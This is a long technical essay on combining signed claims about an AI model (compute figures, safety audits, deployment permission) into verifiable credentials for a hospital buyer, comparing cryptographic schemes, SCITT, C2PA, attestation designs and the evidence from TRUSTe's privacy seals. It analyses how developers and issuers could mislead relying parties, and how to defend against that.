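The computing time is negligible either way. In tests of their extended version of AtoSa, Li and colleagues measured 0.92 milliseconds to generate a tag for 128 claims and 0.34 milliseconds to sign one claim. Checking one signature took 1.29 milliseconds, and re-randomising a signature with its tag took 0.45 milliseconds. Organisations need much more time to agree on a list of claims.

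### The developer knows both secrets

The mathematics ensures that all the claims in a credential carry the same tag, but not that each issuer examined the same model. The developer could send the auditor the small model's weights with the large model's list and tag. Every check in step 3 would succeed, and the auditor would sign a truthful test result under the wrong tag.

When the applicant is a person, an issuer can compare their face with a passport before signing. People also have a reason not to share their tags, since a friend who is given the secret γ can act under their name and perhaps use their other credentials. A developer that uses one model's tag for another takes no such risk, because it owns both models and already knows both secrets.

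The issuer therefore has to check what the tag refers to. For example, if the list includes a hash of the model's weights, the auditor can hash the file it tested and refuse to sign if the hashes differ. But if all five issuers do this and the hospital can see the hash, an ordinary bundle also prevents the splice. The tag then adds only merging and unlinkability, which this developer hardly needs.

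### Hiding which issuer signed

A credential's issuer can reveal information about its holder. Sanders and Traoré give the example of a person who proves their age with a credential from the local town hall. The person can hide their address, but the town hall's public key reveals roughly where they live. With issuer hiding, the holder proves that the signature comes from someone on a list of acceptable issuers without revealing which one.

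In a 2021 design by Bobolz and colleagues, the relying party signs the list. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025) describes the steps. In the running example, the hospital chooses which issuers it would accept, creates a signing key for this purpose, signs each issuer's public key, and publishes the signatures. The developer proves in zero knowledge that it holds a claim valid under some public key, and that the hospital has signed that key. The proof reveals neither the key nor the issuer's signature.

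Its size also doesn't depend on the length of the list. A more direct method is to prove that the key is the first on the list, or the second, or the third, and so on, but that proof grows with every name. Sanders and Traoré report that presenting a credential with the signed list takes 688 bytes. They shorten the presentation by writing the verification equation so that every listed key appears in it in the same way. The holder then adds one curve point to the signature to cancel the keys of the issuers that did not sign. This method takes more computation than the signed list when a credential has more than a few dozen attributes.

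Xie and colleagues object that every relying party has to keep its list up to date, and that holders have to keep fetching the latest version. They also found a flaw in how the 2021 design handles withdrawn credentials. Holders show that a credential is still valid using signed data from the issuer, but this data still passes the check after the issuer withdraws the credential, so a dishonest holder can keep using it. In Xie and colleagues' own scheme, each issuer publishes a sorted list of the hashes of withdrawn credentials, and holders prove that their credential's hash falls between two neighbouring entries. Presenting a credential takes up to a second. The holder also chooses the set of issuers to hide among. In the example, the hospital would need to inspect this set, because the developer could otherwise add issuers that the hospital does not trust.

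For claims about AI systems, the benefit of hiding an issuer depends on which issuer is hidden. The developer may have a good commercial reason to conceal which cloud companies it uses. If the hospital would accept a compute figure from any of ten providers, and all ten measure compute the same way, the hospital loses little by not knowing which one signed.

An audit's value depends much more on who did it. The hospital may want to ask the auditor what it tested and who paid for the work. If one of ten listed auditors is later found never to have run its tests, the hospital will also want to know whether that auditor examined the model the hospital bought. If the issuer is hidden, the hospital can only ask the developer for a new proof against a list that omits that auditor.

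Hiding issuers also makes it hard to judge whether two claims are independent. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, point out that requiring two identity providers adds no independent assurance when the accounts at both depend on the same email address. Similarly, two hidden auditors could belong to the same parent company. The privacy may also be weaker than it seems, since Sanders and Traoré note that the multi-issuer aggregate scheme they discuss hides issuers only if the issuers are honest. For most claims about models, then, it is better to name the issuer and hide particular figures where necessary.

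### Weighted issuers and claims that expire

Most multi-issuer schemes treat every issuer alike. Li and colleagues let issuers have different weights and let the relying party set a minimum total weight. They designed this for blockchains in which a participant's influence depends on how much money it has staked. An issuer could simply sign with 50 separate keys to get a weight of 50, but the work would then grow with the weight, and changing a weight would mean issuing new keys and credentials.

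The scheme publishes a list of weights instead. When presenting a credential, the holder marks each issuer with 1 if that issuer signed and 0 if it did not. The holder then multiplies each mark by that issuer's weight, adds the results, and proves that the total is correct and that the same marks produce the combined public key used to check the signature. If the proof did not tie the marks to that key, a holder could claim the weight of an issuer that had never signed.

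Adding up weights makes sense when the issuers all vouch for the same thing, as when many shareholders delegate their votes to one person. It works badly for the five claims in the example, because the hospital needs every kind of claim and extra weight for one kind cannot replace another. Suppose the regulator and the auditor each have a weight of 3, each provider has 2, the developer has 1, and the hospital requires at least 7. The auditor and the two providers reach 7 without the regulator, so the credential passes although the developer has no permission to deploy. The regulator, auditor and developer also reach 7, with no independent report of the compute. Weights could still be useful within one kind of claim, for instance if six auditors of different standing had tested the model. Li and colleagues leave open how to set the weights, but an issuer's conflicts of interest would be an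 obvious factor.

The expiry mechanism is more relevant to the example. The scheme divides time into epochs, typically of a day or a week. Each issuer has a long-term key and an epoch key z, which it replaces at the start of every epoch. The developer has a second secret number δ, and D = h^δ becomes a second part of the tag. In epoch number j, issuer i's signature is:

sᵢ = T^(xᵢ + yᵢmᵢ) × D^(j × zᵢ)

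The left factor covers the claim and stays the same. The right factor covers the epoch, and the hospital accepts only the current one. When a new epoch begins, each issuer erases its old epoch key, computes a new right factor for each tag on its records, and makes these factors available. The developer fetches them and doesn't have to reapply.

An issuer can therefore withdraw a claim by not renewing it. If epochs end on Sundays and the regulator withdraws its permission on a Tuesday, the credential still passes until Sunday and then fails. Daily epochs would shorten the delay, but every issuer would have to publish new values every day.

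That requirement is awkward for claims about the past, such as Provider A's compute figure. Provider A has to renew the claim every epoch, because the hospital's check includes the current epoch key of every issuer in the aggregate. If Provider A goes out of business, its claim becomes unusable within one epoch. A bundle avoids this, because each claim can have its own expiry date or none.

Li and colleagues report that presenting a credential aggregated from 128 parts takes 10.68 milliseconds on average on a laptop-class processor. This includes merging the parts and proving the total weight, but not fetching the renewals from 128 issuers. In a separate comparison with a fixed total weight of 256, the simple method, which uses multiple keys, took 16.1 milliseconds to present a credential and 31.5 to check it. The new scheme took 7.0 and 16.7 milliseconds when 64 issuers shared that weight,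 but it was slightly slower than the simple method when 256 issuers had a weight of 1 each.

For the hospital, the credential would take 800 bytes and the five issuers' public keys another 2,160, together about six times the size of an ECDSA bundle with its keys. The speed and size would be acceptable in this example, but five issuers with unequal kinds of claim have little use for most of what the scheme adds.

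### Binding claims to a file

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file also copies any secret stored in it. Proof of holding a secret therefore can't identify the weights the way it can identify a person's device, but the file's hash identifies them exactly.

DiVerify, a system by Okafor and colleagues, attaches several claims to one signed software package, for instance from a login service, a hardware key and a report on whether the signing program had been altered. They show that collecting such claims without linking them is unsafe, because an attacker could replay an old login claim next to a fresh proof from a hardware key and appear to control both at once. DiVerify therefore gives each signing session a random number that every provider has to include in its claim. If a provider can produce only a fixed output, a trusted intermediary has to tie that output to the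 session. Signing with DiVerify takes less than 400 milliseconds.

The five issuers in the example have no common session, since Provider A may finish its work months before the auditor starts. But each issuer can write the hash of the weights into its claim before signing. The hospital can then compare the five hashes and immediately reject the audit of the small model. Unlike a session number, the hash doesn't show when an issuer signed, so each claim also needs a date.

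The hash ties the claims to one model only if each issuer computes it from a file it has handled. An issuer that copies the hash from the developer's email is repeating the developer's claim. The auditor can hash the weights if it receives them, but if it tests the model over the internet, it sees only the model's answers. Provider A may never have seen the final weights, for example if the developer began training on its machines and then moved the unfinished model to Provider B. In that case, Provider A could sign "4 × 10^25 operations, ending with file c", and Provider B could sign "2 × 10^25 operations, starting from file c and ending with file w". The hospital can then follow the hashes from w back to c and add the two operation counts.

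The hash of the weights can also cover too little. A model's answers also depend on its standing instructions, its safety filters and the software that runs it. The developer could remove a filter after the audit without changing the hash. To cover these parts too, the auditor can hash all the files it tested and sign a Merkle root over them, but then any routine software update changes the root.

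### When the weights change

Developers often fine-tune or quantise a model after testing it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at a particular task. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Both produce a file with a new hash, as does saving the same weights in another format. The existing claims remain valid, but they refer only to the old file.

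A lineage claim repairs the link with a signed statement such as "file v is file w after 4-bit quantisation with this program and these settings". The hospital follows the claim from v to w, finds the original claims, and then has to decide which of them still apply to v.

| Change | Compute figure | Audit result | Permission to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another file format | Still applies | Still applies if the conversion is exact | Probably still applies |
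| Quantisation | Still applies | Needs at least a partial retest | Depends on its terms |
| Fine-tuning | Needs the extra operations added | Needs a retest | Depends on its terms |

Fine-tuning with 10^24 operations would raise the total in the example from 6 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25. The audit result can't be updated by addition, because a short round of fine-tuning could remove exactly the refusals that the auditor tested. The lineage claim would still be true, but it establishes where the file came from and doesn't establish how the new model behaves.

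If only the developer signs the lineage claim, the developer could also falsely state that an untested model is a quantised copy of a tested one. Quantisation is fairly easy for someone else to check. If the program gives the same output every time, a checker with the original file can run it again and compare hashes. A trusted execution environment could also run the program and sign a report of the input file, the program and the output file, so that the developer doesn't have to show anyone the weights. Repeating a fine-tuning run is more expensive, and two runs often don't give identical files. A checker could instead compare the fine-tuned weights with the originals, since they usually stay close, but this gives evidence that the models are related, not an exact record of the training.

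Lineage can also be incomplete. A developer can train a new model on the answers of an older one, a technique called distillation. The two files may have no weights in common, so comparing them would not reveal the connection. If the developer leaves the older model out of the lineage, the hospital still sees an unbroken chain of valid signatures.

### Machines as subjects

Even with a correct hash, the hospital can't tell which weights produce the answers it gets, because it buys access to the model over the internet and never receives a copy of the weights. Remote attestation by the machine that runs the model can show this, if the signed report includes a hash of the weights that the hospital can compare with the one in the audit.

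Tags work better for machines than for files, because a chip can hold a secret that its owner can't easily copy, so only that chip can prove it knows the secret. Li and colleagues mention that anonymous credentials are already used this way in Direct Anonymous Attestation, which is part of the specification for a common type of security chip. It lets a machine prove that it contains a genuine chip without revealing which one.

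However, the secret identifies the hardware, which may run a different model tomorrow. The hospital therefore needs a recent report as well as a genuine chip. It would also need reports from all the machines that serve its requests, since the developer could run the audited model on one machine and a cheaper model on the rest.

### An agreed name

The issuers could also agree on a name, such as "Model 7", and write it in their claims. A name needs no special cryptography and works with every signature scheme. It stays the same when the developer fine-tunes or quantises the model. Provider A can use it before the final weights exist, and a person reading the credential can understand it.

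But the developer will usually decide which files count as Model 7, and it could give the auditor the small model under that name while selling the hospital the large one. All five claims would name the same subject, so the splice would succeed. A register of names and hashes would help if the developer could not secretly change its entries, but a reader would still need to know which version each issuer had examined.

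| Method | What the hospital learns if the check succeeds | How splicing could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed name | All the issuers used the same name | The developer gives the issuers different models under one name |
| Tag | All the issuers signed under the same secret | The developer uses one model's tag for another |
| Hash of the weights | All the claims refer to the same file | An issuer copies the hash without examining the file |

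In the example, the most practical choice is a bundle in which every claim contains both the name and the hash of the file its issuer handled, with lineage claims that connect the different files. If the developer then sends the auditor the small model and calls it Model 7, the auditor's own hash will not match the others.

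## What does the authority vouch for when it seals unchecked claims?

Suppose all five claims in the example do concern the same model. The registry seals them without checking whether they are true, so its signature can't mean that they are. The signature's meaning depends on what the registry promises to do before signing. Designers of software logs, photo records and device checks have made different choices about what to promise.

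### A registrar that logs statements

In March 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a standard for software supply chains. It generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares registration to a notary's work.

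Each signed statement has an envelope, which names the issuer and the subject, and a payload, which contains the claim itself. If the registry in the example ran a SCITT service, the auditor's claim would go through these steps:

1. The auditor, or the developer on its behalf, logs in to the registry and submits the signed claim.
2. The registry checks the auditor's signature and traces the auditor's key back to a list of authorities it accepts. It also checks that the envelope names an issuer and a subject.
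3. The registry applies its registration policy, a set of conditions for entering the log. The policy can be as loose as accepting every statement from a known issuer.
4. The registry adds the claim to the log.
5. The registry returns a signed receipt, which the developer attaches to the claim.

None of these steps requires the registry to read the payload. The auditor can encrypt it or submit only a hash, so the registry may log a claim without seeing it, much as Coconut's agencies sign claims they haven't seen. But the standard allows a service to inspect certain types of payload, and the hospital has to check this registry's policy to find out whether it does.

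A service must also register every version of its policy in the log as a signed statement, apply the latest version, and keep enough information for an outsider to repeat the checks. The registry can therefore change its rules at any time, but it can't easily hide which rules it applied to the auditor's claim.

The registry's signature on the receipt means the claim had a valid signature from an issuer the registry accepts, met the policy in force at the time, and is in the log. A relying party may check the receipt and skip the issuer's signature. This is convenient for a hospital that doesn't have the auditor's key, but the hospital then depends on the registry to have identified the auditor correctly.

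Each SCITT statement has one issuer, so the five issuers would get five receipts and no seal over the whole set. They can group their claims by writing the same subject identifier in every envelope. This identifier is the agreed name from the previous section and has the same weakness. If two issuers contradict each other about the same subject, the log contains both statements and the reader decides whom to believe.

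### Inclusion proofs and equivocation

A receipt contains the registry's signature on the root and an inclusion proof, which is a Merkle proof like the one described earlier. Birkholz and colleagues give an example of a receipt for the last entry in a log of eight, where the proof needs three hashes. The hospital can check a receipt without contacting the registry.

But the proof covers only one version of the log, and a dishonest registry could equivocate, which means showing different versions to different parties. Suppose the auditor reports a pass and later withdraws it. The registry shows the hospital a log whose eighth entry is the pass, and shows the regulator a log whose eighth entry is the withdrawal. It signs a root for each log, so both receipts verify.

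Neither the hospital nor the regulator can detect alone that the registry has shown them different logs. If they compare receipts, they find two different signed roots for a log of eight entries, which is strong evidence against the registry. If the regulator looked later, when the log had twelve entries, the roots would differ even if the registry was honest. They would then need a consistency proof, a few hashes which show that the first eight entries of the longer log are unchanged.

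Birkholz and colleagues require logs to be append-only and free of equivocation. They require receipts to support inclusion proofs but make consistency proofs optional. They expect auditors of the log (not the safety auditor in the example) to find any inconsistency easily. That works only if somebody with access compares what different readers received. Many people may do this for a log that everyone uses, but perhaps nobody would for a small registry read by a few hospitals.

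According to the standard, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". If the auditor registers a false pass, it can correct the claim later, but the original stays in the log with the auditor's signature and a registration time, so the auditor can't credibly deny having made it. This makes lying riskier if somebody discovers the lie and can punish it. The standard leaves liability and loss of reputation to each industry, and issuers can still choose which statements to register.

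The registration time shows that the auditor had already signed the claim, so the developer can't produce an audit in June and pretend it was in the log in March. It doesn't show how long before registration the auditor signed, and claims may be registered in a different order from the one in which they were signed.

### A signer that disclaims part of what it signs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording how somebody made a photo, video or document. A camera or an editing program attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, to the file. C2PA calls each statement in the record an "assertion" and uses "claim" for the signed list of statements. Here, "claim" keeps its usual meaning of one statement.

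In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) has the software produce the record as follows:

1. The software collects claims about the file, such as the camera model, the edits and a hash of the content.
2. It enters the hash of each claim in one of two lists. The "created" list is for claims that the signer makes itself, and the "gathered" list is for claims that came from elsewhere, such as another program or a person typing in a caption.
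3. It signs both lists with the signer's key and usually embeds the record in the file.

Altering either a created or a gathered claim makes the check fail. However, C2PA holds the signer responsible only for the created claims, which the signer makes itself. A gathered claim "is not attributed to the signer", so the signature means only that the claim was in the record when the signer signed.

C2PA gives the example of a GPS location, which cameras often write into a photo's file outside the signed record. If the software only hashes those bytes as part of the file, the signer is not responsible for their accuracy. If it copies the coordinates into a created claim, the signer asserts that the location is right. The coordinates and the signing key are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that the signature is valid can't tell whether the signer vouches for the location.

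Even the created claims come with no independent check. According to C2PA's explainer, Content Credentials establish that the information is well-formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by a party on a known trust list, but not whether it is true.

The two lists are also fairly recent. An older format had a single list, and although new software may no longer produce it, readers' software should still accept it. In the newer format, what the signer vouches for depends on how it has configured its program. According to *Writing assertions and actions*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for programmers, the initiative's software by default puts only the hash that ties the record to the file in the created list, and everything else in the gathered list. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore vouch for almost nothing, not even the edits its own program made.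 The guide recommends that programmers choose the settings deliberately.

Another party can add its own signature inside the record. *Identity Assertion*, a specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), lets one party sign a list of claims that will appear in the record. Each additional party needs a separate identity assertion. The outer signer then seals the record with these signatures inside. A photographer's inner signature generally means that the photographer authorised the work or took part in it, regardless of who made the software.

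If the registry in the example adopted this format, it could list all five issuers' claims as gathered. Each issuer would sign its own claim together with the hash of the weights, and the registry would seal the set. The hospital could then see that the audit result came from the auditor and that the registry had disclaimed that result.

However, the registry couldn't disclaim everything, because a standard C2PA record must have at least one created claim, the hash that binds the record to the file. If the registry never received the model's weights, it would have to copy this hash from the developer and vouch for it. It could avoid vouching for an unchecked hash by hashing the weights itself, but an authority that wants to vouch for none of the contents would need a different format.

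### An aggregator that combines other checkers' results

A server for AI work often has a main processor from one manufacturer and AI chips from another. In remote attestation, a single checker (or "verifier") may not know what normal evidence looks like for both. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several verifiers can divide the work. It is an early IETF draft from May, so the details may change. The draft mentions the cost of building a single verifier for all components, and adds that manufacturers may not want to disclose their reference values, which are the measurements they expect from a device in good order.

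Suppose Provider A wants to show that its servers ran an approved program for counting operations. In the hierarchical pattern, one organisation runs a lead verifier:

1. The server's evidence goes to the lead verifier, which checks any signature on the whole. If the signature is invalid, the process stops.
2. The lead verifier splits the evidence by component. It sends the main processor's part to one component verifier and the AI chips' part to another. If a part has no signature of its own, the lead verifier signs it so that the recipient knows where it came from.
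3. Each component verifier appraises its part and returns a signed result.
4. The lead verifier checks these signatures and combines the results. It may apply rules of its own or add further claims. It then passes on the combined result, either to the relying party or to the server, which can show it to others.

The lead verifier's signature means that component verifiers it trusts returned these results for the evidence it sent them, and that it reached the overall verdict under its own rules. The lead verifier does not repeat the component verifiers' work.

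The cascaded pattern has no lead verifier. Each verifier appraises the part of the evidence it understands and forwards all the evidence, with its result, to the next. The last verifier combines the results and sends the combined result back along the chain to the first, which signs and delivers it.

| | Hierarchical | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between verifiers | The lead and each component verifier fully trust each other | Each verifier fully trusts its neighbours in the chain |
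| Whom the relying party has to trust | The lead, and through it the others | Every verifier directly |
| Who receives all the evidence | The lead | Every verifier |
| Damage from one compromised verifier | A lead can approve a bad device, combine results wrongly or leak evidence; a component verifier can falsify its own part | Any verifier can block the process, falsify results or leak evidence |

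Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier in the hierarchical pattern a single point of failure, but the cascaded pattern has a possible point of failure at every step. It also spreads confidential evidence more widely. Competing companies would probably accept the hierarchical pattern more easily, because the component verifiers don't have to trust one another. The companies would still have to agree on who runs the lead verifier, because if Provider A runs it, Provider A signs the verdict about its own servers.

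The hospital could rely less on the lead if it received each component verifier's signed result as well as the combined one. The draft requires component verifiers to sign their results in the hierarchical pattern and recommends it in the cascaded pattern. But it doesn't specify a format for the combined result, so a lead could check the signatures and then leave them out of what it sends. The signatures also protect only against tampering along the way, not against a chip manufacturer's verifier approving a faulty chip.

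### Which errors would make the seal false?

These seals differ most clearly when something goes wrong. With some, the authority has broken its promise, while with others its signature is still accurate even though the reader has been badly misled.

| What went wrong | SCITT receipt | C2PA signature | Lead verifier's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim is false | Still accurate | Inaccurate if the claim is in the created list | The combined verdict may be wrong |
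| The named issuer never signed the claim | Inaccurate | Still accurate if the claim is in the gathered list | Inaccurate |
| Another reader received a different version | Inaccurate if the two logs conflict | Still accurate | Still accurate |

The SCITT receipt is the closest match for the registry in the example, which can check five signatures and keep a log without knowing anything about AI. The registry couldn't support a lead verifier's overall verdict, because it has no basis for saying that the model as a whole is acceptable. With a C2PA signature over gathered claims, the registry would vouch for too little unless it also undertook to check the inner signatures.

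### Do readers take a seal for a check?

These distinctions help only readers who notice them. The best-documented cautionary example is the privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. TRUSTe, an American organisation, let websites show its seal if they met its requirements for handling personal data, but it relied mainly on the websites' own assessments. Its competitor BBBOnLine investigated applicants in more detail.

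Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether websites with seals were safer. He compared the seal programs' membership lists from January 2006 with safety ratings for about half a million of the most popular sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's programs had entered a different email address in every sign-up form they found and counted the messages that followed. They had also installed the software each site offered on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware.

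| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It also remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

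Three failures are too few to show that the BBBOnLine seal helped, although its figures look better. The seal's effect was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was even unfavourable to it. Stricter checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates in total and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

Edelman explains the TRUSTe result by adverse selection, meaning that the sites with most to gain from a seal were the ones that deserved it least. A seal should raise a sensible reader's confidence only if

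P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

where the left side is the share of trustworthy sites that have the seal. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A registry that accepts every properly signed claim would treat true and false claims alike, so at best the two sides would be equal and the seal would say nothing about truth. If developers with weak models were keener to have it, the seal would be a bad sign.

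The problem also seems to have grown over time. None of the 28 sites with the TRUSTe seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These counts are not limited to popular sites. Edelman had no safety ratings from the early years, so he assumed sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He suggests that the first members' good reputation may have made the seal valuable to later, less careful ones.

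TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version came out. It called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful applicant had to change something first. TRUSTe's figures and Edelman's can both be true, because SiteAdvisor was testing for different things. TRUSTe's rules at the time set no limits on spyware in downloads or on the number of emails a site could send, so a site could earn the seal honestly and still send its customers large amounts of email.

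Edelman argues that the comparison is fair because users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, they read more into TRUSTe's seal than it had promised, and TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. His evidence for how users interpret seals is indirect, because he measured websites rather than their visitors' beliefs. He notes that hundreds of companies kept renewing the seal, for up to $7,999 a year, and that they could easily test whether it brought in customers. He also cites research on price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing sales.

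### The case against TRUSTe

TRUSTe promised some checks and did not carry out all of them. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement over charges that the company had deceived consumers. TRUSTe stated on its website that it recertified every company with a seal each year. According to the FTC's complaint, the company failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not require its clients to update privacy policies that still described it as a non-profit.

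TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to report in more detail on its children's privacy programme. The order prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes, and from giving other companies the means to do so. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The company's chief executive expressed regret but described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that TRUSTe estimated it had missed fewer than 10% of the recertifications due in that period.

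An FTC attorney quoted by the legal news site JD Supra said this mattered because consumers can't test companies' privacy claims themselves and often rely on seals from supposed experts instead. The hospital is in much the same position, since it can't count the operations in a training run that finished months ago.

The case would be less help against the registry in the example. The FTC could point to a promise of yearly checks that TRUSTe had not kept. A registry that says openly that it checks only signatures has made no such promise, so it may have deceived nobody even if many readers misunderstand its seal. The developer is more likely to deceive people, for instance by advertising the model as "certified by the registry". Because of the ban on giving others the means to misrepresent a certification, the registry could take the precaution of dictating the exact words that developers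 may use about its seal.

### Labels, named issuers and rules that ignore the seal

One remedy is to label each claim with what the authority did about it. C2PA's two lists do this in a basic way, but the label "gathered" would mean little to a hospital manager. "The auditor signed this; the registry has not checked it" is clearer. Instead of a single green tick, software could also show separately whether the issuer's signature, the receipt and the dates are valid, as Birkholz and colleagues suggest. Labels still depend on the honesty of whoever sets them, and Edelman's finding that an unreliable seal lasted for years is a reason to doubt that such labels change what readers believe.

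Naming the issuers more prominently than the registry should help more, because it directs attention to the party that knows the facts. If the hospital sees "Provider A reports 4 × 10^25 operations", it knows whom to ask about the figure and whom to blame if it is wrong, and it can look up what else Provider A has signed. This works only if each issuer's own signature survives the sealing, as it does in a SCITT log or with CAWG's inner signatures.

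The most dependable remedy is for the hospital to write rules that give the seal no weight as evidence of truth. For example:

- Accept a compute figure only if a cloud provider on the hospital's own list has signed it.
- Accept an audit result only if a listed auditor has signed it, the claim names the test, and the hash matches the model on sale.
- Accept a permission only if the regulator has signed it and confirms that it is still in force.
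- Use the registry's receipt only for the registration time and the claim's place in the log.

The hospital can test such rules by imagining the same five claims without the registry's signature. It would lose the independent date and the chance to compare its copy of the log with other readers' copies, but no claim should become less believable. If one does, the hospital has been treating the seal as evidence that the registry checked the claim.

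SCITT allows these rules, since relying parties may verify the issuers' signatures again and apply any conditions they like. Applying the rules takes staff time. A large hospital group could keep its own list of auditors, but a small clinic would probably look for one symbol it could trust. A trade association could maintain a common list for its members, which would save most of the work. The association would then be an authority itself, and the clinics would have to know how carefully it had chosen the names.

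Edelman also proposes making seal authorities liable when they certify carelessly, and publishing the complaints they receive. Published complaints would suit a registry, because it could add them to its log without judging them. Liability is better suited to authorities that have promised to check claims. If a registry could be sued for every false claim in its log, it would have to investigate every claim or close. If it closed, the hospital would lose the log as well as the misleading seal.

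## What changes when an issuer gains from a false claim?

If the hospital gives the registry's seal no weight as evidence, it has to rely on the five issuers, each of which could gain by misleading the hospital. In all the cases below, the signatures are valid and the registry has followed its own rules.

### How an issuer can mislead

The most obvious way for an issuer to mislead is to sign a false claim. For example, Provider A might sign a claim of 4 × 10^25 operations when its logs show 9 × 10^25. This is risky because anyone who later obtains the logs can compare them with the signed claim, and Provider A can't credibly deny having signed it.

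An issuer can also sign something true that readers will misunderstand. Provider A could report "4 × 10^25 operations between March and May" when the developer went on training in June. The auditor could report a pass without mentioning that the model had failed the same test twice, or that the developer had seen the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a narrow scope can let an organisation meet its commitments in form but not in substance. A misleading claim is harder to punish than a false one if the issuer can show that it is accurate. A standard form helps if it requires the auditor to state how often it ran the test and what it left out, but whoever writes the form has to anticipate each trick.

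A third option is to withhold a true claim. Provider B, for example, could hold back an accurate figure to delay a rival's launch. The hospital would then have no signature to check and no document to show a court.

Finally, an issuer can collude with the holder. The developer and the auditor might agree on the result before the test begins. Collusion also defeats the protection against splicing. That protection relied on each issuer hashing the file it had handled, but a colluding auditor can sign whatever hash the developer sends.

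### Leaving out the bad result

The developer's cheapest move doesn't need a dishonest issuer. If an honest auditor reports a failure, the developer can simply leave that claim out.

Selective disclosure makes it easier to hide an unfavorable claim because hidden claims are a normal part of such a credential. In a Merkle tree, the salted hash of "failed the safety test" looks no different from that of a harmless business detail. The developer has legitimate reasons to hide some claims, so the hospital can't treat every hidden claim as suspicious. The credential could instead hide a claim's contents but show its type and issuer. The hospital would then see that a second audit result exists and could insist on reading it. This works only for claims included in the credential.

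The developer can also keep hiring auditors until one reports a pass. Suppose the model is unsafe and each auditor, though honest, has a 10% chance of passing it. If the auditors err independently, the chance that at least one of n auditors passes it is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 27% with three auditors, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The hospital sees a genuine pass from an honest auditor and may believe the risk of error is 10%.

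Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a seller who obtains several ratings of an asset and shows buyers only the most favourable. The agencies in their model are honest, and each produces an unbiased signal of what the asset will pay, according to the slides for an earlier talk, *Rating-Shopping* (2008). The published ratings can still be too high on average, because the seller chooses which ones to publish. Shopping brings little benefit when assets are simple, because the agencies give similar ratings. Safety tests of AI models are probably closer to the complex case, because two competent auditors may choose different tests and disagree about what counts as a failure.

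Companies seem to shop for financial auditors too. CFO, a news site for finance executives, reports on research into 142 companies that went bankrupt. Of those that had shopped for an audit opinion, 45% had received a clean one, compared with 19% of the others. The researchers argued that a new auditor is more open to pressure until it has recovered the cost of taking on the client. Shopping is hard to observe directly. The American Accounting Association explains that researchers inferred it from whether a company's choice to keep or replace its auditor fitted a pattern of avoiding bad opinions. Some of the difference in clean opinions may therefore come from other features of those companies.

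Readers can protect themselves if they know that a result exists. If everyone knows that every model has an audit score from 1 to 10, developers with a 10 will publish it, so readers conclude that a silent developer has at most a 9. Developers with a 9 then publish too, and so on down to 1. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, find that sellers have to disclose ratings the market knows about. If buyers are unsure whether other ratings exist, sellers can disclose selectively. Buyers in the paper's model allow for this in the price they pay, but they still learn less from the ratings and make worse investments.

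Silence becomes hard to interpret when some developers hide failed audits and others have no audit to show. Suppose 60 of 100 models have been audited and 12 of those failed. If the 12 developers hide their failures, they and the 40 without an audit make up 52 silent developers. The hospital must then choose between rejecting them all, including the 40 that are hiding nothing, and accepting them all, including every one that failed.

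### What extra signatures add

It seems natural to ask for more signatures. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the model's total compute is below some limit, and it asks three issuers to sign the same statement. If the statement is false, each signs it anyway with probability 0.1. If they err independently, all three sign with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand false statements. But now suppose the three share an interest, as Provider A, the developer and the auditor do. In 5% of cases this interest leads all three to sign together, and in the other 95% they err independently as before. The probability becomes

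0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about 50 times higher. Part of the increase comes from each issuer now signing falsely in 14.5% of cases instead of 10%, but this hardly matters. If the independent errors are made rarer so that each issuer's total stays at 10%, all three still sign about 5% of false statements.

Whether issuers have independent interests matters more than how many sign. A hundred issuers who share the interest would still all sign at least 5% of false statements, while two issuers who err independently would both sign only 1%.

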